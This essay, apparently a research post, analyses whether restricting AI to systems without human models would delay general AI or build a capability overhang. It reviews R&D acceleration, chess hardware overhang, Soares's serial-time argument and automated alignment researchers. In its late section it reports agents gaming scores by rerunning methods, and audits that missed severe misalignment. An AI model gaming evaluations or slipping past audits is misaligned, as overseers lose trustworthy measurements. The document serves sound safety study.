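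Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate that effect from company budgets. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which describes how far a better model can replace more copies of an older one. On those figures, companies would reach the 15% threshold only if they spent at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. The factor comes from a 2023 study. Companies don't publish the share, but it is certainly rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the typical researcher's daily spending on AI climbing to about $600 by late August. Spending doesn't measure how much the research sped up, but companies rarely increase it this fast unless they find the tools useful.

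A more direct test used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes human contributors about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but that their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low apples and leave the high ones. A better model may find harder improvements, but running the same model for longer doesn't help much.

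Tadepalli's paper, published in October 2026, is somewhat more favourable to acceleration. In his model, AI never does all the research, and acceleration requires both that AI researchers get cheaper to run quickly enough and that AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. When he varied his inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it can't be used to answer the objection about waiting for GPUs.

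### Which loops could run without human models?

These measurements of the software loop mostly concern language models, which have human models. A system without human models could drive the loop only if its discoveries made it a better researcher. It might become one by finding a better way to train neural networks on mathematics. If it instead found a better way to filter web pages, the loop would stop, because that would improve language models, which would not be doing the research during a strict phase.

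The work of AI research divides roughly as follows.

| Research task | Does it need human language or judgement? |
|---|---|
| Speeding up kernels and other numerical routines | No, because a computer can check and time the result |
| Comparing network designs and training settings | Mostly no, because the system needs only the scores |
| Proving how fast an algorithm can be | No |
| Finding faults in a large training run | Partly, because much of the evidence is numerical but people wrote the code and its documentation |
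| Choosing and writing text for training | Yes |
| Judging whether an answer is helpful | Yes |
| Deciding which questions are worth studying | Usually, because it depends on what people want the AI to do |

It is hard to say how much of the research each row represents. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, much of the work on language models is in the rows marked "yes". But some useful data contain little human language. A system can practise mathematics and programming on problems that a computer generates and checks, and developers could automate much of that work without human models.

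Judgement may not always require knowledge of people either. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made better decisions about research than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026. Mythos Preview is a language model, so this shows AI can acquire research judgement, but not that it can do so without learning from people. A STEM AI might learn from experience which experiments tend to work, but someone would still need to tell it what the finished product was for.

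Suppose, for illustration, that a system without human models can do 30% of the research work 100 times as fast, while the other 70% takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 70 + 0.3, or 70.3, days, so research runs about 1.42 times as fast. If the system then becomes ten times faster again, the project takes 70.03 days and the speed-up rises only to about 1.43. Because the second improvement adds almost nothing, the speed-up hardly feeds on itself.

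That calculation assumes that research needs the same mixture of tasks as before. Researchers might instead do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, such as running 50 variations of an experiment instead of thinking hard about two. Tadepalli's model allows for this. The last column below uses his formula and central assumption to show the maximum research speed if the automated tasks took no time.

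| Share of the work AI can do | That share runs 100 times as fast, the rest unchanged | Ceiling when cheap tasks can partly replace others |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.42 times | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 370 times |

So the share of research that AI does matters far more than the speed. For language models, that share has been growing quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development largely by itself in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms, and 26% by August. A human-model-free system's share might also grow as it learned longer technical tasks, but only until the remaining work needed an understanding of people. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration can't continue after that, however efficient the system becomes.

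A second limit applies within the technical work. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some algorithms and progress then slows until the others improve. If half of a training run's computing goes on routines that AI can make 100 times more efficient, the whole run becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Some routines also have little room for improvement. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Systems without human text have so far produced gains of this kind, which fits a series of spurts better than a lasting feedback loop.

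If a future STEM AI worked out from mathematics why neural networks learn, it could redesign its own training and make another discovery with the improved version. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than one that improves AI across the board. The narrow kind could make a system far better than humans at only mathematics and programming. They add that a narrow system might still discover something of wider use, such as a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples. People who later built general AI could use that too.

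The chip loops depend less on human language than the software loop does. A technical system could design a chip, simulate the factory and run on the chips it had designed, while people dealt with suppliers and planning officials. It might therefore do more of the work in these loops than in the software loop, though each round would take years. This acceleration would matter little in a five-year phase but might matter a great deal in a thirty-year one.

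Technology could also advance very quickly without a software loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, the world should expect roughly a century of technological progress in a decade, even if computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly. A human-model-free system could substitute for researchers only in some fields, but those would include physics, chemistry and engineering, which chips and power stations depend on.

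## Would holding back human models delay general AI or store up a sudden jump?

Better chips and cheaper electricity do not give an AI system an understanding of people. A human-model-free phase could therefore hold general AI back even while technical AI advanced quickly. But when the phase ended, developers could add human models to everything they had built in the meantime. The first general AI might then be far more capable than the one they would have built without the phase.

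Progress that builds up like this, until developers add a missing ingredient or a restriction ends, is a capability overhang. People use this term and related ones loosely. The online post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that researchers use "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" to mean several different things. Friends the writer asked most often said "hardware overhang" means that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The writer finds that idea useless, because very little hardware would be enough if the methods were good enough. The writer prefers the meaning that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

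### Unused computers and missing ingredients

A cap on the size of training runs would create an overhang, because chips would keep improving while the largest run stayed the same size. Developers could then start a much larger run as soon as the cap ended. In a human-model-free phase, however, developers would already be using their computers to design drugs and turbines, and would lack only the human models.

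A comment under the post describes a related possibility, that researchers are one or a few easy insights away from building general AI with much less computing power than the largest runs use. Somebody would still have to come up with those insights, whereas developers in a human-model-free phase would already know what was missing and would be waiting for permission to use it.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* compares AI to the World Wide Web. The Web could spread quickly in the 1990s because many people already had modems, telephone cables already linked the world, and there was already pent-up demand for what the Web could offer.

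A human-model-free phase would build a similar store. A drug company might buy 100,000 GPUs, write software that keeps them working together for months, and find a training method that needs half as many operations. None of this requires a human model. Once the phase ended, the company could use all of it to train a language model, and so could rivals that had read its papers or bought the same chips.

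### A simple model of the delay

The following model is an invented one, from no published source. General AI needs W years of shared work at normal speed, meaning work on the chips, algorithms and engineering that technical AI also needs. The phase lasts D years, and technical AI multiplies the speed of shared work by k. After the phase, developers need another h years to add human models. General AI arrives when they have finished both jobs:

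arrival = the later of D + h and W/k

Without a phase, it arrives in year W. The table uses W = 10 and h = 1.

| Phase lasts (D) | Speed of shared work (k) | General AI arrives | Effect of the phase | Shared work done by then, in normal years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | Year 10 | None | 10 |
| 5 years | 2 | Year 6 | 4 years lost | 12 |
| 5 years | 0.8 | Year 12.5 | 2.5 years gained | 10 |
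| 12 years | 1 | Year 13 | 3 years gained | 13 |
| 12 years | 2 | Year 13 | 3 years gained | 26 |

If k is at least 1, the phase delays general AI only when D + h is greater than W. A higher k cannot turn that delay into an earlier arrival, but it makes general AI arrive even sooner after a short phase and adds to the surplus shared work that builds up during a long one. In the last row, developers have done 26 years' worth of shared work but needed only 10. If each of those years tripled algorithmic efficiency, the 16 surplus years would multiply it by about 43 million. Efficiency would probably reach a limit long before that, but the first general AI would still start well above the level it needed.

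The result depends heavily on how close general AI is. The phase must last more than nine years to delay general AI that is ten years away, but only a little more than two years if it is three years away. In the three-year case, a five-year phase would postpone general AI from year 3 to year 6.

The k = 0.8 row may be more realistic than the k = 2 rows. Normal progress already includes the help that companies get from technical AI, so k measures only what the phase adds or takes away. A strict phase would take away language-model agents and some of the revenue that pays for computers, and the gains so far from systems trained without human text would not make up for much of that loss.

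The model also assumes that k stays constant, even after the phase, that nobody cheats, and that developers do no work on human models until the phase ends. The last assumption is doubtful, because alignment researchers would probably want to study small language models during the phase to prepare for larger ones. Their experience would help developers add human models afterwards, which would shorten h.

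### How quickly could developers add human models?

General AI arrives h years after the phase ends, and h can matter as much as the length of the phase. In the case with D = 5 and k = 2, if h is three months, general AI arrives in year 5.25. If h is five years, it arrives in year 10 and the phase makes no difference. If h is eight years, the phase delays general AI by three years.

Nobody has built a powerful STEM AI and then taught it about people, so the evidence comes from language models. Training on human judgements of a model's answers, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is probably the part of that teaching that developers can add most quickly.

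In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, argued that developers who had not used RLHF would adopt it later if they ran into problems it could fix, and that doing so was getting easier. In the discussion below his post, a critic who disagreed with him about much else thought that turning GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT had not taken much computing power. If human feedback were all that was missing, adding it might be a matter of months.

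But GPT-3.5 had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Christiano thought earlier chatbots had failed mostly because their underlying models were much weaker. A STEM AI would have almost no knowledge of people for human feedback to draw out.

The first attempts to add human feedback also took longer than planned. In mid-2017 a colleague helped Christiano build a prototype with older, LSTM-based language models, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but says his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. A larger team completed its first project in 2019, after building a lot of new infrastructure. Developers coming out of a human-model-free phase could copy the finished method and skip most of that work.

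They would still have to teach the system language. The training text already exists, and a large training run can take three months or more, so h could be under a year if the first run went well. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that the first run would go well. He expects a training run of 10^28 operations to go better if the developer did one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he does not know how much better. He also asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size trained in 2018 would have been.

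After a human-model-free phase, developers would know how to manage huge training runs on technical data. They would have less recent practice at choosing web pages, training a model to hold a conversation, or noticing when it misleads people. If relearning these skills took three successively larger language models, at a year each, h would be three years.

Reasoning models offer some evidence about how quickly a late addition can raise ability, though the order was reversed. Developers started with language models trained on human text, then trained them to work through problems at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. So a new kind of training can raise ability quickly when the base is already strong. Adding language to a reasoning system might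 not be as quick, since learning from human text may have been the slow part.

People have already downloaded many language models, and a phase that started now could not easily remove them all. Once it ended, a developer could take a shortcut by putting one of these old models in charge of a new technical system, much as Google DeepMind's agents already use specialist models. That might take only weeks. The combined system would understand people no better than the old model did, but that may be enough for a lot of intellectual work.

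For a phase starting in 2026, an h of a few months to three years seems plausible. It could have been much longer for a phase starting in 2015, before the transformer, because developers would still have had to discover how to build good language models.

### Chess on an old computer

Chess allows an unusually precise measurement of how much unused ability a computer can have. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer running a modern program could be and still play at Kasparov's level.

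The program was Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine that does not use a neural network. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slower versions of it and older engines, varying how many positions Stockfish could examine. He used old benchmarks to convert those limits into the speeds of real computers. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second, slightly less than the 70 million or so that an ordinary 486 desktop computer from 1994 manages.

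With the right program, a home computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years at most, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The estimates of computer speed could be off by 20%, perhaps by nearly 50%, but that error is small compared with the overhang. In a 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke noted that Stockfish was still rated about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop.

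The result may not carry over well to neural networks, which today's leading AI systems use. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, did considerably worse on slow processors. It needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, and some old computers might not be able to run a large network at all. The test also kept memory constant, which may overstate how well the oldest machines would perform. On very slow computers, the modern program's advantage shrank.

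For a human-model-free phase, the experiment mainly shows that old hardware can be much more useful than anyone realises at the time. It provides little evidence about how suddenly the gain would arrive, because programmers improved chess programs over decades and nobody was holding back a finished Stockfish in 1994. If a rule held back a known ingredient, it could take effect much faster once the rule was lifted.

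### Christiano and OpenAI on waiting

Christiano was replying to people who thought RLHF research had sped up dangerous AI by making AI more useful. He argued that avoiding RLHF would at best create "an important overhang", in which people would underestimate AI systems for longer, and progress would be slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. He thought this would cancel most of the benefit of the delay, which implies that some would remain.

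He made a similar argument about money, saying he would much rather the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. A company that spends $1 billion on a run may be able to spend ten times as much on the next one. A company that already spends $10 billion would find that harder, so its progress is likely to be steadier. In a human-model-free phase, companies might still spend $10 billion on science models. That would limit the later jump in spending, but it would also leave them with a $10 billion computing system they could switch to general AI.

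ChatGPT is the nearest real example of adding human feedback to a model whose abilities had already built up, but how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) contributed to its impact is disputed. Christiano's critic guessed that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano replied that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public had not realised how good language models already were. The critic later cited the bad behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently built without RLHF, as evidence that the alternatives were much worse.

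Christiano guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both delays are much shorter than the years in the model above, but nobody had been holding ChatGPT back for years. The gap between what people thought AI could do and what it could actually do would probably have closed within months anyway, since Christiano expected GPT-4 to close it.

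OpenAI has used overhangs as an argument for building general AI soon. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to adapt. It also said that many OpenAI staff thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, meaning slow progress from the first general AI to much more powerful successors. If the first general AI arrived sooner, it would have less spare computing power to expand into.

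That argument had an obvious weakness in 2023, because AI companies were still far from the largest training runs they could afford, and a general AI built then could still have been scaled up a lot. Even if OpenAI was right about the overhang, the slower takeoff would have to be worth more than the years of preparation the world gave up for it. For a human-model-free phase, the argument is still a reason to worry about the last row of the table, where general AI arrives three years late into a world with 26 years' worth of shared work.

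### Does lost progress come back?

Stein-Perlman thinks people who cite overhangs as a reason not to slow AI down often claim too much. He considers a rule that limits the computing power of training runs. Progress would speed up later only if the rule ended suddenly or developers found a way around it, and they could then catch up with where they would have been without it. If the limit stayed in place or rose gradually, the delayed progress would not arrive all at once.

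He describes two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, developers jump to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they continue from where they left off at the old speed, so a two-year pause delays everything after it by two years. He expects something in between, partly because AI progress normally brings in money, talented researchers and user data. Developers who pause miss some of these gains, which makes it harder to catch up.

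A human-model-free phase would probably allow more catching up than a limit on training runs would. Developers would still practise large runs, hire researchers and earn money, so most of the shared work would continue. They would mainly lose what comes from serving people, such as conversation records and chatbot income. In the arrival model, those losses count as part of h or as a lower k.

A rule against human models could end suddenly in several of the ways Stein-Perlman thinks a limit could. It could expire on a fixed date, a court could strike it down, or a government could abandon it after a rival country made an alarming advance. In the last case, developers might add human models in a hurry and be less likely to check the results carefully.

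There is little historical evidence that technologies leap forward after a pause. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger imagines a five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities while hardware continues to improve. He looked for similar jumps in other technologies, and his short answer was that there were none. According to a later comment on the post, this partly happened with land speed records, but the faster progress did not last. US navy tonnage between the world wars looked similar, but other great powers' navies did not follow the pattern and the causes seemed different.

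This evidence is more useful against the general fear that pauses lead to sudden jumps than against the same fear about a human-model-free phase. Heninger looked for technologies that stopped and then caught up, whereas most AI technology would keep developing during such a phase. The Web is a closer comparison, since computers and telephone networks had developed for other purposes before it arrived.

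Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, lists overhangs among the ways that slowing AI could backfire. Progress could build up during the slowdown, and a civilisation that had not adapted to it might suffer when it arrived. He still thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would slow down for several years as it approached superintelligence. He warns against imagining a single pause after which the race resumes, and prefers restrictions that continue to apply at each new level of ability, with a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough. If developers could add human models only in approved steps, the stored progress would not all arrive at once.

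Carlsmith's larger worry is that algorithms would keep improving somewhere during a pause. At the usual estimate of algorithmic progress, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. If published discoveries from technical AI doubled the rate of improvement, the project with 10% would need about 13 months. That assumes the discoveries also helped with language models, but many of them would not.

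Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but he doubts the controls could last for decades. In the arrival model, a phase of a few years gains time only if general AI is already close or if the phase slows the shared work. He also suspects that narrow "tool" systems would provide less of what people want from advanced AI than their supporters hope. If so, pressure to end the phase would grow, and it might end before D + h had passed W.

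### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI's position on suddenness and speed has shifted. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reported that the company had come to see general AI as the result of steady improvement rather than a single dramatic breakthrough. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Fortune (2026), so it is now hard to cite OpenAI as an opponent of slowing down. The reversal is smaller than it seems, because the 2023 statement also said that it would probably be important for developers to slow down together at critical moments.

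Spare computing power has become scarcer too. According to Second Thoughts, before ChatGPT factories made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. The AI industry has since used up much of that spare capacity and now faces a shortage. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time for new computing power. On current trends, a company could have a trillion-dollar computing cluster in about 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

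The shortage weakens the case that a limit on AI spending would lead to a sudden jump, because developers would have to order most of the extra chips after the limit ended. They could still put more of their existing chips into one large training run, and Epoch AI notes that training runs may keep growing quickly even if a company's total computing power grows more slowly.

A human-model-free phase would avoid much of the wait for chips. If technical AI were profitable, companies would already have staffed, powered data centres full of chips. They could start training a general model on the day the phase ended, then use the same chips to run many copies of it. A comment on Stein-Perlman's post estimated that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 GPUs to train but could run on about eight. At eight GPUs per copy, a company that ended the phase with a million GPUs could run 125,000 copies as soon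 as training finished.

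## Would alignment research gain more than it loses?

Extra years help alignment researchers only if they can use them well. A human-model-free phase would change how many years they have, which tools they may use, and how many people can build general AI by the time it ends.

### Hubinger's objection

Hubinger wants safe advanced AI to reduce the danger from later systems too. It could show how to build safe AI, help with alignment research, or give its owners a decisive lead. STEM AI might provide the lead, but he says it is the only one of his 11 proposals that can't do alignment work. It is supposed to be safe because it never thinks about people, so it can't think about how to align AI with them.

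He worries that STEM AI could therefore create a "vulnerable world", Bostrom's term for a world with technology so advanced that civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless people get much better at preventing dangerous uses of it. Better chips and training methods could create such a world by letting many more people build general AI.

Suppose ten companies can afford to build general AI, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 82%. If technical AI makes building so cheap that 200 groups can do it, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below 2%. Even if alignment research cut each group's risk to 0.5%, it would be only about 37%. These figures are too pessimistic if the first builders can use their systems to protect everyone from later ones.

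Hubinger's possible remedy, using STEM AI to develop whole-brain emulation, would have its own risks. An emulation is the most complete human model possible, so developers would have to keep it away from the technical AI that helped create it. Detailed brain scans might also help someone build a brain-like general AI before anyone had emulated a useful researcher.

### Work that extra people cannot hurry

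In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, used a simple model to explain why alignment researchers need calendar time. He was replying to researchers who admit their work speeds up general AI but say it helps alignment more.

In the model, aligning general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people taking ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four 25-year chunks. Researchers can work on all four at once, but adding people to a chunk doesn't shorten it, so this part takes at least 25 years. Soares calls this serial time, because each step in a chunk has to wait for the one before.

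If general AI arrives in year 26, the researchers finish with a year to spare. If it arrives in year 24, each of the four chunks needs another year. The researchers have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years of work and still can't align the system. Another thousand people wouldn't have helped, because they could only have finished the parallel work sooner.

In this model, the project fails if the phase brings general AI forward from year 26 to year 24, even if the phase's profits pay for all the parallel work. Delaying general AI from year 24 to year 26 saves the project, even if the phase also makes the parallel work slower and more expensive.

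Soares expects long chains like these because he thinks alignment needs new concepts. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often develops around slightly wrong ideas, and a younger generation has to learn those ideas thoroughly before it can replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, they will take more than five years even with a large budget.

He also argued that the best alignment researchers rarely speed each other up, because each new one pursues a different research direction. Good support might make a researcher twice as fast. But if every direction takes 30 years to explore, starting more of them at once doesn't produce an answer any sooner.

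Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had made a broader version of the argument in 2013. He thought safe AI would depend more on mathematical insight, while builders of unsafe AI could assemble it from many pieces and would benefit more from computing power, so he suspected faster economic growth was bad news. On this view, an economic boom from new medicines and materials could harm alignment even if technical AI never improved an algorithm.

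One critic gave Yudkowsky's argument less than a 1% chance of being right because it relied on so many separate claims. A respondent put the odds between two and four to one that alignment contains problems that require insight and are hard to divide among many people. Others expected a weak economy to make people less cooperative and more willing to take risks with technology, in which case the wealth from technical AI would help.

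### How firm is the 25-year limit?

Two years matter so much in Soares's model because it assumes the serial work takes exactly 25 years. Nobody knows the real figure. If it is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 40 years, moving the arrival of general AI from year 26 to year 24 lowers the chance of finishing the serial work in time from 53% to 47%. The phase could make up for this loss by adding a lot of parallel work. If it raised the chance of finishing that work from 70% to 80%, the chance of finishing both would stay at about 37%.

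The serial chunks might also get shorter. Researchers could meet the year-24 deadline by working about 4% faster from the start, or 25% faster from year 20 if better tools reached them only then. Technical AI could plausibly speed up a chain of experiments this much, but it is harder to see how a faster chip would help someone find the right concept.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) supports part of Soares's reasoning. Trammell writes that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements. Automated AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work.

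But Trammell is writing about AI research in general, so these limits would also slow the builders of general AI. Soares's argument holds only if the serial work left in alignment takes longer than the serial work left in building general AI. A reader asked him whether he had a similar model for building general AI, and guessed that he thought little serial work remained. The large gains from making models bigger are consistent with that view.

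Trammell also expects the limits to move as people find better ways to divide research and put it back together. AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately, which might allow a large one-time increase in the number who can usefully work together. But their similarity is also a weakness, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

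### Learning from advanced systems

Many researchers think the most useful alignment work will become possible only when advanced AI exists. Soares has an invented character argue their case, saying that alignment is hard to study without an artificial mind to examine. Once such a mind exists, the character says, more of the best scientists will want to work on it, and companies will have a clearer reason to pay them.

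Some knowledge about AI is easier to get from better systems, as a participant in the discussion of Soares's model illustrated with image recognition. Researchers struggle to interpret what a small network has learned from handwritten digits, but they can mostly interpret the patterns in a much larger network trained on photographs.

Soares doubts that a human-model-free phase would give researchers much time. He expects several developers to make the same discoveries at about the same time, poor security to let secrets out, and excited people to persuade themselves that it is safe to continue. He hopes for a few years at most between early general AI and something much more dangerous.

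A human-model-free phase would give researchers an advanced system to study before that point. They could look for signs that a STEM AI had developed goals of its own, and it would be less able to mislead them. They would learn much less about flattery or about how a system represents human values. To enforce the phase, inspectors would also need tools that find human models inside a system, which would give governments and companies a reason to fund interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside).

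### What automated researchers have done

If AI can do alignment research itself, 900 person-years of parallel work might take very little time. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced political bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger test from Anthropic's fellowship programme, covering ten such failures.

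For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests, and the agents used the scores to choose their next attempt. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

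The agents found improvements for all ten failures. Anthropic says in its summary that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original scores and perfect ones. The best methods also did better on tests the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six human researchers' methods.

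The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead than the averages suggest. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans were paid $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results.

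Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on automated safety audits. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released version, closed 72%. This is some evidence that a weaker model can help align its successor.

The improvements may have had worse side effects than the passing results suggest. In the main experiment, the small models got worse at following instructions for all ten failures, in several cases by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

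An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that such methods will always carry over to commercial systems. Nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. Two human researchers closed 23% of the performance gap between the models in seven days. After five more days and about $18,000 of computing, the agents had closed 97%. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement.

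Both studies used problems with a clear score, but many alignment problems have none. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. Scores can also miss serious problems. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models in September 2026, it found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

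These results don't refute Soares, because the agents ran hundreds of short experiments, many at the same time, and he already considered that kind of work easy to divide. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. The results don't show whether agents could shorten a 25-year search for new concepts.

### What would a strict phase give up?

All these automated researchers are language models and contain human models, so a strict phase would ban them. They would be hard to replace with a system that has no model of people. To recognise sycophancy, for instance, a system has to model what a user believes and wants to hear.

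A looser phase could keep the language models of 2026 for alignment research while forbidding anyone to build stronger ones. To compare the choices, suppose alignment needs 2,000 person-years of work, including a chain of steps that takes 12 years, and 100 human researchers are available. Improving agents would multiply the researchers' output by five from the end of year three, while the frozen 2026 models would only double it.

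| Policy | General AI arrives | Person-years done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phase | Year 10 | 3,800 | Enough work, but the chain is two years short |
| Strict phase | Year 13 | 1,300 | The chain is finished, but 700 person-years are missing |
| Looser phase | Year 13 | 2,300 | Both are finished |

In the looser phase, somebody could connect the old language models to the new technical systems, so inspectors would have to keep the two apart for ten years or more.

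People who agree with Soares should not mind losing the agents much, because they think the parallel work would get done anyway. Those who expect agents to do most alignment research have much more reason to object, and might reject a phase even if it delayed general AI by several years. So the two groups can agree about how long a phase would last and when general AI would arrive, but still disagree about whether the phase would help.

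### Alignment work without human models

Some alignment research needs no human model. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists ways to interrupt an agent safely, limit its side effects, specify its task formally and contain it. The best-known methods for aligning general AI are less suitable for work without human models. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them, so the systems learn what persuades people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some results from such methods might carry over if an independent program replaced the human judge.

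Recent systems show which parts of the work a technical AI might take on. The systems in the table all used language models, so a strict human-model-free phase would rule them out as they were built.

| Work | Recent example | Could a system without human models do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing sycophancy and deception | Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | Very little of it |
| Training a strong model with a weak one | Anthropic, April 2026 | Partly, for mathematics and code that a program can score |
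| Finding patterns inside a model | Steering a model away from sycophancy, August 2026 | Partly, if people label the examples |
| Proving that an algorithm is correct | Google DeepMind's quantum-algorithm agents, 2026 | Yes, if people write the specification |
| Making experiments run faster | AlphaEvolve's faster kernels, 2025 | Yes, for much of the numerical work |

Formal verification is probably the best fit for a STEM AI. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program meets an exact specification. A STEM AI could prove, for example, that the software confining another system gives that system no network access. But people would have to write the specification, and nobody knows how to write one for "does what people want". A defender of Soares's view said in the 2022 discussion that alignment isn't a property anyone could prove by deduction, although proofs might help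 with more abstract questions about how alignment works.

Interpretability work is harder to divide between a technical system and people. In the August study, the agents used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal representations as it writes, to produce less sycophantic training examples. A technical system could compare the internal states behind two sets of answers and calculate the adjustment. But people would have to tell it which answers were sycophantic and check that the adjustment had removed the flattery rather than just made the model ruder.

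A mathematical theory of learning could be worth more than either. It might explain when training gives a network goals of its own, and a STEM AI that discovered it would shorten the serial work that automated researchers have so far not taken on. To find the theory, the system might have to reason about agents in general, which Garrabrant already found worrying. The theory could also show companies how to train more capable AI. Soares was relatively unworried about this danger in theoretical alignment research, partly because he expected its researchers to avoid publishing discoveries that would speed up general AI. A company that owned a STEM AI would have less reason to hold back.

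### Early but helpful, late but harmful

A human-model-free phase could bring general AI forward from year ten to year eight and still help alignment, but only if four conditions held. The longest chain of necessary steps in alignment research would have to fit into eight years, perhaps because technical AI had shortened it. Alignment researchers would have to get enough of the phase's profits and tools to do more in eight years than they would have done in ten with language-model agents. What they learned from technical systems would have to apply to systems that understand people. Finally, general AI would have to stay too difficult for careless groups to build first.

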